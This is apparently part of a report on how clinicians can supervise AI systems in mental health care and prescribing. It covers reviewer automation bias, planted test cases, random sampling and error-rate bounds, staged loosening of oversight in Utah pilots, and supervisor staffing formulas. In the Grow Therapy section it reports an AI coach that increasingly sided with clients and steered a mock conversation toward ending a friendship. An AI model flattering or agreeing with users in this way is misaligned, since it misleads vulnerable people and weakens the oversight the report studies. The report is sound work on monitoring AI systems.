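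Help with open-ended diagnosis has been less reliable. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Doctors did improve in the newer trials with language models, which suggests that the design of the tool matters too.

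If Sánchez is right, that is another reason to show supervisors excerpts in the user's own words, since a "low risk" label alone would be much harder to check. None of these trials had clinicians reading mental health conversations.

### Recording one's own judgement first

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other wrote down its own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

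Doctors who assessed cases before seeing the AI scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Doctors who went first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. The 688 seconds rose to 723 when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

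This result doesn't rule out answering first as a remedy, because the trial measured average performance with an AI that scored 87% by itself, and deferring to such a system raises the average. A supervisor is needed when the AI is wrong, and in Xu's experiment, both lay people and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. But answering first doesn't always prevent deference. Every doctor in Chanda and colleagues' study answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, and they still gave up 23 correct answers.

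The extra minute or so seems worthwhile for decisions that are hard to reverse. The reviewer's answer should stay hidden from the AI, because agreement gives false reassurance if the AI has already seen that answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctors' diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when doctors pasted in their own answers first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

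### Planted test cases

A service can also plant invented errors among real cases, to measure how many its reviewers catch or to keep them alert. The two purposes need very different numbers of planted errors. Evans and colleagues planted 100 cases over nine months, few enough not to change how the radiologists worked, and suggest the method as a routine audit. They gave the cases fictitious names and records, blocked them from official reporting, and told radiologists the truth only when they tried to file an abnormal result. A mental health service would need a similar safeguard to stop reviewers from phoning an invented user or sending the police to an address.

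Changing reviewers' behaviour takes many planted cases. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. They interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In later experiments, the bursts also made baggage screeners and laboratory staff who check cervical smears better at telling targets from harmless images. The benefit fades within a few dozen cases.

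Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried keeping the rate of targets high throughout. Their volunteers, who were not radiologists, looked for targets that appeared in 4% of images. Either two people searched each image, or one person searched with enough planted targets to raise the rate to 44% and got feedback on each planted one. The planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in the ability to tell images with targets from images without. In the first experiment, people also spent 23 seconds on an image before declaring it clear, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided the results did not justify one.

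If reviewers would otherwise meet one error in 1,000 conversations, the service would have to add about 110 conversations with planted errors to bring the rate to 10%, and about 780 to reach 44%. Adding 110 would increase the workload by 11%, which some services could manage. It is unknown whether a 10% rate would work for people reading conversations.

### Breaks, confidence scores and training

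Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call in the middle of the watch, could reduce or remove the decline in attention. Telling people how they were doing also helped, but urging them to concentrate did not. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) also describes a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These results come from laboratory watches, so they don't establish how long a clinician should read transcripts. Short shifts are still easy enough to adopt, though they require more handovers, and they address only fading attention, not the problem of rare errors.

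Showing the AI's uncertainty ought to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful cases, but a confident low score also gives them a reason to look away from a cancer the AI has missed. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study could see a score from 0 to 100 for each mammogram, with any suspicious spots marked. Compared with their own reading six weeks earlier without AI, they took 13 seconds per image instead of 21 and correctly cleared 86% of healthy women instead of 67%. But they found 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, missing 39 that they had found before and finding 16 that they had missed.

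Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. None of these studies tests a display whose stated confidence reliably matches how often the AI is right. AMIE's stated confidence did not reliably match its accuracy, so a service should check for this problem on its own past cases before showing confidence numbers.

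Training is the remedy organisations turn to most readily. All 44 doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier experiments that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A service should still teach its supervisors what its AI gets wrong, since they can't look for failures they have never heard of, but completing a course doesn't show that they will catch those failures.

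### A second reader

Two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated. With unrelated misses, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9%. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one person overlooked a rare target, a partner searching the same images tended to overlook it too. Chen and Howe summarise the finding this way: two searchers together missed no fewer targets than the better of the two did alone. The misses overlap because both searchers expect to find nothing and the same targets are hard for both.

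Showing two reviewers the same AI output can make complacency worse. The Swedish radiologists who missed cancers when they used AI worked in pairs and discussed any image that either had flagged. But both saw the same AI score, and they did not discuss images that neither had flagged. A second reader of AI conversations should therefore start from the transcript, without seeing the AI's note or the first reader's verdict.

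Even then, a second reader doubles the work of review, and MASAI's results suggest that a well-tested AI can replace some of that work without loss. The AI in MASAI examined the mammogram, so an AI second reader would likewise need the full transcript. In a mental health service, a second clinician is probably best kept for the few decisions where a miss could be fatal, such as closing the case of someone who was recently suicidal.

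## Checking a sample and loosening oversight in stages

Grow Therapy's AI coach had 352,649 conversations with therapy clients in about ten months, and the company's clinicians read only some of them. Scult and colleagues explain how the company supervised the rest. All five have a stake in the company's work, because three are employees, one advises the company, and one does research with it.

### How Grow Therapy supervises its coach

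Supervision begins before any client uses the coach. The psychologists who wrote its instructions ruled out diagnosis, prescribing, changing a treatment plan, guiding a client through trauma and handling a crisis. The company tests each new version on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. Others have minor problems, to test whether the system raises false alarms. If a version does well, the company gives it to some real clients, keeps others on the old version and compares the results.

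Besides the safety model that watches for crises, another language model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read a subset, giving priority to conversations in which the safety system raised an alarm. They also read a larger share of those that scored badly or ran unusually long, and a random sample of unflagged conversations.

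This reading turned up the needless crisis referrals for panic symptoms that led the company to adjust its thresholds. It also showed that the coach had been siding with clients in their disputes with other people. The coach could draw on a long stretch of earlier conversation, and it adopted the client's version of events more as it accumulated more of it. After the company shortened the coach's memory, the coach scored better on not simply agreeing with clients.

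A mock conversation in the paper illustrates this kind of failure. A client complains about a friend who blames bad behaviour on bipolar disorder. Over four replies, the coach goes from sympathy to declaring that the friendship has been draining the client for too long. A clinician approving those replies one at a time could easily have passed most of them, because the problem is where the conversation is heading.

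Shortening the memory may make a crisis harder to detect, since an earlier message can contain a warning sign that helps explain a later one. A service that shortens it should test its crisis detection again. Scult and colleagues report no such test.

Clients' language also became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, according to the scoring model. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, calls results of this kind "early signals, not clinical proof". Even that may overstate their value, because a client may well also sound more hopeful when the coach agrees that the friend is to blame.

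### Why a service needs a random sample

Clinicians confirmed flagged conversations as poor about four times as often as unflagged ones. The automated scores therefore help reviewers find problems, but the fourfold difference does not show how many problems the scores miss. That depends on the share of conversations the system flags. If it flags a share *f*, and poor conversations are four times as common among those, the flags catch this share of all the poor conversations:

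4*f* / (1 + 3*f*)

A system that flags 5% of conversations would catch only 17% of the poor ones. It would have to flag 20% to catch half. Scult and colleagues do not report what share of conversations Grow Therapy's system flags.

A service could work this out for itself. Suppose it has 10,000 conversations in one week and flags 500. Its clinicians read 200 of the flagged conversations and 200 chosen at random from the rest.

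| Group | Conversations | Read by clinicians | Poor ones found | Estimated poor ones in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 950 |

The service had about 1,150 poor conversations, or 11.5%. If its clinicians had read only flagged conversations, they would have seen a rate of 40% and not known that most of the poor conversations were unflagged. Pooling all 400 conversations they read would give 25%, which is too high because they read a much larger share of the flagged group. The estimate for the unflagged group is rough, and the true number of poor conversations in it could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,400.

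Without the random sample, a failing scoring model can make the service appear to improve. If the model stops detecting cases where the coach sides with clients, it raises fewer flags and clinicians find fewer problems.

Reviewers should not know whether a conversation was flagged. If they see a low automated score before reading, automation bias may lead them to agree with it, which would exaggerate the difference between flagged and unflagged conversations. Scult and colleagues do not say whether Grow Therapy's reviewers could see the scores.

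The paper leaves out other figures an outsider would need to judge the system. It does not report how many conversations clinicians read, how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed. It also does not give the share of real crises that the safety model detected, or say whether clients' symptoms improved. The account is good evidence that reading a sample can uncover faults that a company can fix, but much weaker evidence that clients were safe.

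### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a clinician reads 100 randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong. The true error rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. If errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers check 100 cases and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 100 would be free of errors less than one time in 20. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%.

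The same formula gives the chance that a sample will contain at least one example of a rare error.

| Cases read | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of including an error that occurs once in 100 | Chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 95% |

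A sample of 100 is good for finding common faults, such as the coach's tendency to take sides. But it has only a 10% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and at Grow Therapy's volume such an error would have happened about 350 times.

The number of cases checked matters far more than the percentage. Reading 5% of 1,000 conversations gives a sample of 50 and an upper bound of 6%, while reading 5% of 100,000 gives a sample of 5,000 and a bound of 0.06%. A company's promise to check "5% of conversations" therefore gives little assurance if it has few users.

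The bounds in the table also hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *c* of errors, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *c*). For reviewers who catch only a third, like the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, the bound would be 9% after 100 cases with no errors found and 1.8% after 500. A service needs planted test cases to estimate *c*.

Reading conversations at random is a slow way to find the rarest and worst errors, so a service needs other methods for those. A language model can search every conversation and flag some for clinicians to check, as in the Ash audit. This can find errors far too rare for a random sample of a few hundred, provided the model can detect them. Complaints and follow-up calls can reveal harms that no reader would have spotted in the text.

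### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different use of samples, in which doctors check everything at first and then gradually less. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some state rules for a year while a company tries out an AI system. Several of these pilots involve prescriptions.

Doctronic's system renews about 190 common drugs, including citalopram, the antidepressant that Mina took. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the system's stages. According to a briefing from the same department, Legion's system renews only psychiatric drugs and must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or mania. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system goes further and writes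 first prescriptions for acne.

| Company | A doctor approves each prescription | A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Then a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Stage of up to 500 patients, daily | A sample each week |

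Patients lose some protection each time oversight is loosened. When a doctor approves every prescription, any error the doctor notices never reaches the patient. When the review happens afterwards, the patient may already have the drug, but someone can still phone them. When reviewers check only a sample, most wrong prescriptions that reach patients are never reviewed.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of the approval stage, but it does not apply to later stages.

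Outside experts have also differed. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the law professor Michelle Mello considered the review of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients a meaningful safeguard. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) urged wariness, even though refilling prescriptions looks like a modest step.

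### What the stages can prove

If Nolla's doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. After 500 patients with no errors, it is 0.6%. These limits are useful for mild acne but would be alarming for a system that decided whether a suicidal person needed help.

The limits on what Nolla's AI can do probably protect patients more than the first 100 approvals do. The AI can choose only from a fixed set of treatments that go on the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. These limits work from the first day and don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem. Passing the stages would not settle the legal position. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system needs approval as a medical device.

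Doctronic's first stage covers 250 patients and a list of about 190 drugs, so doctors would see an average of little more than one patient per drug, and probably none for many of them. A clean result might come mostly from blood pressure tablets and provide no evidence about the blood thinner apixaban, which is also on the list. The agreement requires 250 patients in total, although JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the requirement as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be a much better test.

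Accounts of Doctronic's next stage differ too. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases. If the doctors found no errors, reviewing 1,000 cases would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, compared with 3% for 100 cases.

The pilots mostly measure how often the AI and a doctor agree, rather than safety. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, so it can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time. A system could also pass with a dangerous renewal among its four disagreements, so a pass mark for agreement needs a separate rule for serious errors. Doctronic does rate its disagreements by risk. In an update after about three months, the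 Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incidents.

Doctronic's agreement rates were lower than Legion's pass mark. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it raised the figure to 97%.

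The higher figure is hard to interpret because the second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. In a fairer test, another doctor would also review a random sample of the cases in which the first doctor agreed with the AI, without seeing either earlier decision. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

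Doctors also disagree with one another, so 91% agreement might be as high as two humans would reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside a measured rate for pairs of human reviewers, along with the results that triggered each change of stage. If companies comply, outsiders will be able to check whether a system moved to lighter oversight because it performed well or only because it reached the required number of patients.

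None of this shows what happened to the patients. A reviewer who looks at a prescription the next day cannot see a side effect that starts three weeks later. In its update on Doctronic, the state acknowledges that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most outcome measures come in later stages. A service could phone a random sample of patients after a month, including some the AI turned down. For an AI coach, a follow-up PHQ-9 would serve the same purpose, as long as somebody also tried to reach the people who did not answer.

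### When to tighten oversight again

Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a corrective plan. But the agreement has no rule for returning to an earlier stage. Ending a pilot takes the service away from everyone who uses it, so officials may hesitate until the evidence of harm is strong. They could act sooner if the agreement listed the conditions for returning to full review.

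One such rule is to return to reviewing every case when the weekly sample contains too many errors. Suppose reviewers read 50 random cases a week, the service normally has an error rate of 2%, and full review resumes whenever a sample contains four or more errors. At the normal rate, this would happen by chance about once a year. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the rule would have a 75% chance of catching it in the first week. A rise to 4% would take about seven weeks on average to trigger the rule, so reviewers should also watch the running total.

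For serious harm, a service should not wait for a pattern. Reasonable triggers for tightening oversight at once would include:

- a death or serious injury to which the AI may have contributed
- a missed crisis that a competent clinician would have recognised
- a planted test case that reviewers fail to catch
- a backlog that leaves the scheduled sample unread
- a new group of users, such as teenagers, or a new kind of problem

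Operators can limit the extra review to the affected cases. If Doctronic's system mishandled a blood thinner, doctors could go back to approving every blood thinner prescription while still checking only a sample of those for hay fever tablets. Tightening oversight of an AI coach is harder because its replies cannot wait for a clinician's approval. Its operator could instead have clinicians read every conversation the same day, lower the threshold for alarms, or stop the coach from discussing the topic it mishandled.

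Loosening oversight should require much more evidence than tightening it, since reviewing too much for a month mainly wastes staff time. Before a service moves from checking every case to checking a sample, it should have reviewed enough cases from each important group. A total of 500 patients is not enough if 450 of them had the same simple problem. The service should also have no unexplained serious errors and proof that its reviewers catch errors planted to test them.

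The company should also be liable for harm from errors that the sample misses. Nolla's contract (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from disclaiming legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. This gives the company a reason to look for problems beyond the cases it has promised to review.

### What a model update does to the evidence

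A clean sample is evidence about the version of the system that produced it. If Nolla's AI handled 500 patients without an error and the company then replaced the model, the 0.6% bound would apply only to the old model.

Small adjustments raise the same problem. Doctors who reviewed Doctronic's refusals thought that 31% were overly cautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. The extra approvals would be borderline cases of the kind the old version refused, so its record on approved renewals would be of little use in judging them. The reviewed refusals are a good place to start testing, but a system tuned on those cases also needs to perform well on new ones.

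After each update to an AI that handles prescriptions, the company can run the new version on old cases, without sending anything to a pharmacy, and have doctors read every case in which the old and new versions disagree. This takes less work than starting the review again from nothing. If the versions give the same answer in 490 of 500 cases, doctors have only ten to examine. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions share, so doctors still have to review a random sample of new cases afterward.

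Old conversations are less useful for testing a coach. A transcript records how a client answered the old version, and a different first reply might have led the client to say something else. Grow Therapy uses simulated clients because they can respond to whatever the new version writes, but they can only have the problems somebody thought to give them. The company also gives a new version to some clients first, which is a sensible next step, particularly if clinicians read more of those clients' conversations.

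Frequent updates therefore limit what a company can prove by sampling. Suppose a company changes its coach every two weeks and reads 100 random conversations from each version. Unless it can show that the versions behave alike, the upper bound never falls below 3% for any of them, even after years of clean samples.

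## How many users one supervisor can oversee

A clinician who spends five minutes on each conversation needs more than eight hours to read 100 conversations from a new version of an AI coach. Someone also has to review users who are not improving and phone those who trigger alerts. A company can add users much faster than it can hire clinicians, so it needs to work out how many users one supervisor can oversee.

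### The ratios in collaborative care

The AIMS Center's *Caseload Size Guidance for Behavioral Health Care Managers* (2025) suggests 80 patients for a full-time care manager whose patients mostly have depression or anxiety. It suggests 60 if the patients have more complex conditions, such as bipolar disorder or opioid addiction, or if the care manager also has to work with families and schools.

Both figures come from dividing up the care manager's time. Someone who spends 75% of a full-time job with patients has about 130 hours a month for appointments. With 80 patients, that is 98 minutes each per month, usually as three or four short contacts. With 60 patients, it is 130 minutes each. (The guidance labels both tables "80 on caseload", but the second calculation only works for 60.)

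The psychiatric consultant's time is much scarcer. The AIMS Center allots two to three hours of it a week for each care manager. One hour is for the caseload review (about as long as weekly supervision in Doncaster), 30 to 60 minutes are for preparation, and the rest is for notes and unscheduled questions. For a caseload of 60 to 80 patients, this comes to 1.5 to 3 minutes per patient a week.

A consultant can work with so little time because most patients are not discussed in any given week. The AIMS Center's *AIMS Caseload Tracker Report Quick Guide* sets a target of four to eight patients per weekly review, which is 5% to 10% of a caseload of 80. The guide's other targets can be used to check roughly whether that is enough. They allow for up to 65% of the caseload, or 52 patients, not yet having responded to treatment for depression. But no more than 10%, or eight patients, should go two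 months without either improving or having a consultation. The consultant therefore has to discuss about 44 of those 52 patients in two months, or five a week. This is within the weekly target but leaves little room for patients who need a second discussion.

These ratios come from experience and budgets, not from trials comparing caseloads. The AIMS Center says a caseload should be large enough to pay for the programme and small enough to keep care good. It cites two studies. One found that clinics with a half-time care manager were less likely to keep their programmes going, and the other is about missed appointments. The tracker guide also gives a different target, 50 to 75 patients. The right size was still under discussion in October 2025, when a conference held a session called *CoCM Caseload Size: Determining the Sweet Spot* (LePoire, 2025).

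A company could easily misuse the consultant's ratio by applying it to an AI system that replaces the care managers. A consultant who spends two to three hours a week on each care manager could cover 800 to 1,600 patients in a 40-hour week. But 13 to 20 care managers would also work with those patients, giving each patient 23 to 30 minutes a week. Without the care managers, the consultant's two or three minutes may be the only human attention a patient gets.

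### Experiments on hospital monitoring

Researchers have tested heavier and lighter patient loads on telemetry technicians, who follow many hospital patients' heart rhythms on screens away from the ward. According to the grant summary for one such experiment on Grantome, hospitals seemed to set the number of patients per technician mainly by what the technology allowed, with little knowledge of how much a person can take in. An AI company could make the same mistake, because a dashboard that lists 50 users can also list 5,000.

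*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. Participants also had to document events and make phone calls, as they would at work. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients, but one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The more patients participants watched, the longer they took to report the fibrillation. Those with 48 patients missed a 20-second target significantly more often than every other group.

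These results do not establish that 40 patients is a safe load, because each group had only about eight people, too few to detect a modest rise in failures between 16 and 40 patients, and response times lengthened as loads increased. The number would not apply to an AI service anyway, because a clinician who reads alerts does not have to watch a live signal. But performance would probably still decline gradually as the load grew. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) staged simulated arrhythmias in hospitals and found that responses slowed as nurses' perceived workload rose. Experience did not affect response times.

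Remote intensive care is closer to supervising an AI service, because the staff do several kinds of work and must decide what to do first. *Optimizing Tele-ICU Operational Efficiency Through Workflow Process Modeling and Restructuring* (Becker, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied a centre in New York State where one doctor, three nurses and a data coordinator covered about 100 patients in nine units. Its computer model of the centre's work closely reproduced how long new patients actually waited for their first video assessment.

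In the model, raising admissions from 23 to 27 a day, an increase of 17%, lengthened the average wait by 64% for the doctor and 89% for the nurse. Spending three minutes on the doctor's first assessment instead of two lengthened the wait for the doctor by only 13%. The centre then started putting new patients ahead of routine checks on good practice and letting whichever clinician was free see them first. The average wait for the doctor fell from 132 minutes to 51, close to what the model had predicted. But in the model, the doctor's routine checks now waited four hours or more, which was acceptable because they only had to be done within the 12-hour shift.

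A remote doctor can cover 100 patients because each patient has staff at the bedside. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* describes a similar centre in Tokyo that supports 60 beds, all with nurses on the unit. Doctors who work inside intensive care units have far fewer patients. *The intensive care unit balancing act* (Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch, 2026) reports a median of 8.5 per specialist in the United Kingdom. In one British study, death rates were lowest at an average of 7.5 patients per specialist. They were higher when specialists had more patients and also when they had fewer, perhaps because specialists with very few patients get less practice. Studies in the United States, Australia and New Zealand found no link between death rates and the number of patients per specialist.

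Thomasian and colleagues suggest that other staff may make up for a specialist's heavier load. Intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand had a median of eight beds per specialist but three per doctor of any kind. The user of an AI coach may have no other clinician at all, so applying a ratio from intensive care would give each supervisor too many users.

They also cite research showing that doctors spend less time on the patients they reach late in a ward round. The same could easily happen in a caseload review, so supervisors have good reason to start with the most urgent cases.

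Meeting a staffing ratio also does not guarantee that supervision helps. ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, describes the TELESCOPE trial in 30 Brazilian intensive care units, half of which added daily rounds with a remote specialist. HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* reports that among 15,230 patients, stays averaged 8.1 days with remote rounds and 7.1 days without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial compared remote rounds with usual care, so it cannot show whether a specialist with fewer patients would have done better.

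### The fan-out formula

Engineers face a similar problem when one person controls several robots. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can control at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, gives a common version of the formula:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can run ten robots. The paper cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve robots.

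Suppose each user of an AI coach needs ten minutes of a supervisor's attention every two weeks. Two working weeks contain 4,800 minutes, so the formula gives a fan-out of 480 users. This figure is useful as an upper limit, but it would be dangerous to assign a supervisor that many users.

The main problem is that the formula leaves out the harm that waiting can cause. A robot that gets stuck while the operator is busy loses some time, but a suicidal person who has to wait may die. An average of two weeks between reviews doesn't help someone who has a crisis on the second day. The formula also works best when robots need help at different times, but a faulty update to an AI coach could send hundreds of users to the supervisor on the same afternoon.

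Neglect time is also much harder to measure in people than in robots. Olsen and Wood first estimated it by letting simulated robots run until they finished or got stuck, but the estimates were too high, partly because real operators often stepped in earlier. They got better results by measuring how long a robot kept making progress after a command, which was easy because a stuck robot stopped moving. Continued activity is a less reliable sign of progress in a user, who may keep chatting every night while getting worse.

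Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. Likewise, a supervisor with 480 users would have to reread the history of nearly every user who needed attention, while a care manager with 60 patients might remember their histories.

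A mental health service has to estimate a supervisor's workload in advance. Engineers can find out how many robots one person can supervise by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, but a service should not add patients until some of them come to harm.

### A staffing formula

An estimate has to cover routine reviews, alerts, the checking of samples and some spare time:

*H* = *N* × (*r* + *a* × *t*) + *S* + *R*

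*H* is the number of supervisor hours needed each week, and *N* is the number of users. The scheduled review time, *r*, is an average over all users, including those nobody reviews that week. Each user triggers an average of *a* alerts a week, and each takes time *t* to handle. *S* is the time for reading samples, and *R* is a reserve for busy periods.

Suppose an AI coach has 10,000 users and about 1,160 conversations a day, the same volume as Grow Therapy's. The other assumptions are:

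- Supervisors review 10% of users each week, at six minutes each. That is the top of the AIMS Center's range of four to eight patients in 80, at the fastest pace in the University of Washington's guide.
- One conversation in 100 involves a real crisis, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It raises about 33 alerts a day, or 231 a week.
- An alert takes 20 minutes on average. Some take five because the user was joking, and others take an hour of calls.
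- Clinicians read 300 random conversations a week, at five minutes each, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1% if all were clean.
- One clinician is on duty for alerts at all times, which takes 168 hours a week.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews | 1,000 users × 6 minutes | 100 |
| Alerts | 231 alerts × 20 minutes | 77 |
| Random sample | 300 conversations × 5 minutes | 25 |
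| Reserve | 168 hours on duty − 77 hours of alerts | 91 |
| **Total** | | **293** |

If supervisors spend 75% of a 40-hour week on this work, as the AIMS Center assumes for care managers, each provides 30 hours a week. The service then needs ten supervisors, or one for every 1,000 users, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A full-time psychiatric consultant covers a similar number, 800 to 1,600 patients, but works with 13 to 20 care managers, whom these supervisors would not have.

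The reserve is nearly a third of the total, so a finance department might see it as waste. The clinician on duty could use some of it to read the random sample, as long as they drop that work whenever an alert arrives. Filling all of it with scheduled phone calls would be a mistake, because calls are harder to interrupt.

A service with 1,000 users would get only three or four alerts a day, but keeping a supervisor on duty day and night would still take 168 hours a week. That would require about six supervisors, or one for every 170 users. Small companies therefore have good reason to share an on-call team.

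The result depends most on how many users get a scheduled review. A rule like the one for the invented eight-week course, which put 110 of 200 people on the list, would flag 5,500 of the 10,000 users. Reviewing them all would take 550 hours instead of 100, and the service would need 25 supervisors. If the company budgets for ten, most of the flagged users will not get a review that week.

The 20 minutes per alert is also a guess, and a service should replace it with a measurement. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* describes software that British researchers built to run this kind of test with clinicians who remotely monitor heart failure patients. Participants work through batches of alerts, "call" the patient and choose what to do, while the software records how long each case takes. An AI company could run a similar test before launch with old or invented conversations.

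### What happens when alerts double

If a change to the detector lowered its specificity from 98% to about 95%, alerts would double from 33 to about 66 a day, and handling them would take 154 hours a week. The staffing plan already has one clinician on duty at all times, which is 168 hours a week, so the weekly total would stay at 293 hours and staffing would seem sufficient.

The people behind the alerts would wait far longer, though. In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random, one clinician handles them in order, and the time each one takes varies widely around an average of *t*. If the clinician is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before the clinician starts on an alert is

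*t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

| Alerts a day | Share of time the clinician is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 46% | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 69% | 45 minutes |
| 60 | 83% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 66 | 92% | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 70 | 97% | 11 hours 40 minutes |

Doubling the alerts makes the average wait 13 times as long. At 72 alerts a day, the clinician would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. The same effect appeared in the New York centre's model when admissions rose.

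The waits in the table are long-run averages. A queue takes time to build, so one busy hour would not leave people waiting until morning. But the model uses the same average alert rate day and night. If alerts bunch together late in the evening, waits then will be longer than the table shows. The clinician may also work less well under pressure. Experiments with people who control air traffic or missiles have found that performance drops when they are busy for more than about 70% of the time. At 70%, this service could handle about 50 alerts a day.

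Putting a second clinician on duty would cut the average wait at 66 alerts a day from 3 hours 40 minutes to about five minutes. That is shorter than the 17-minute wait when one clinician handles half as many alerts, because two people who share a queue are less likely to both be busy when an alert comes in. This is a strong argument for a central team, since a therapist who receives only their own clients' alerts cannot share the load. But the extra cover would raise the total to 461 hours a week, so the service would need 16 supervisors instead of ten, or one for every 625 users.

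A cheaper option is to handle the most serious alerts first. Suppose the clinician could tell from the alerts which 11 of the 66 were urgent, and always took those next. Urgent cases would then wait about 22 minutes on average, and the other 55 about 4 hours 20 minutes. The New York centre's routine checks could safely wait, but a suicidal user whose alert looks minor might come to harm. The service would need to review a sample of the lower-priority alerts to find out how often this happens.

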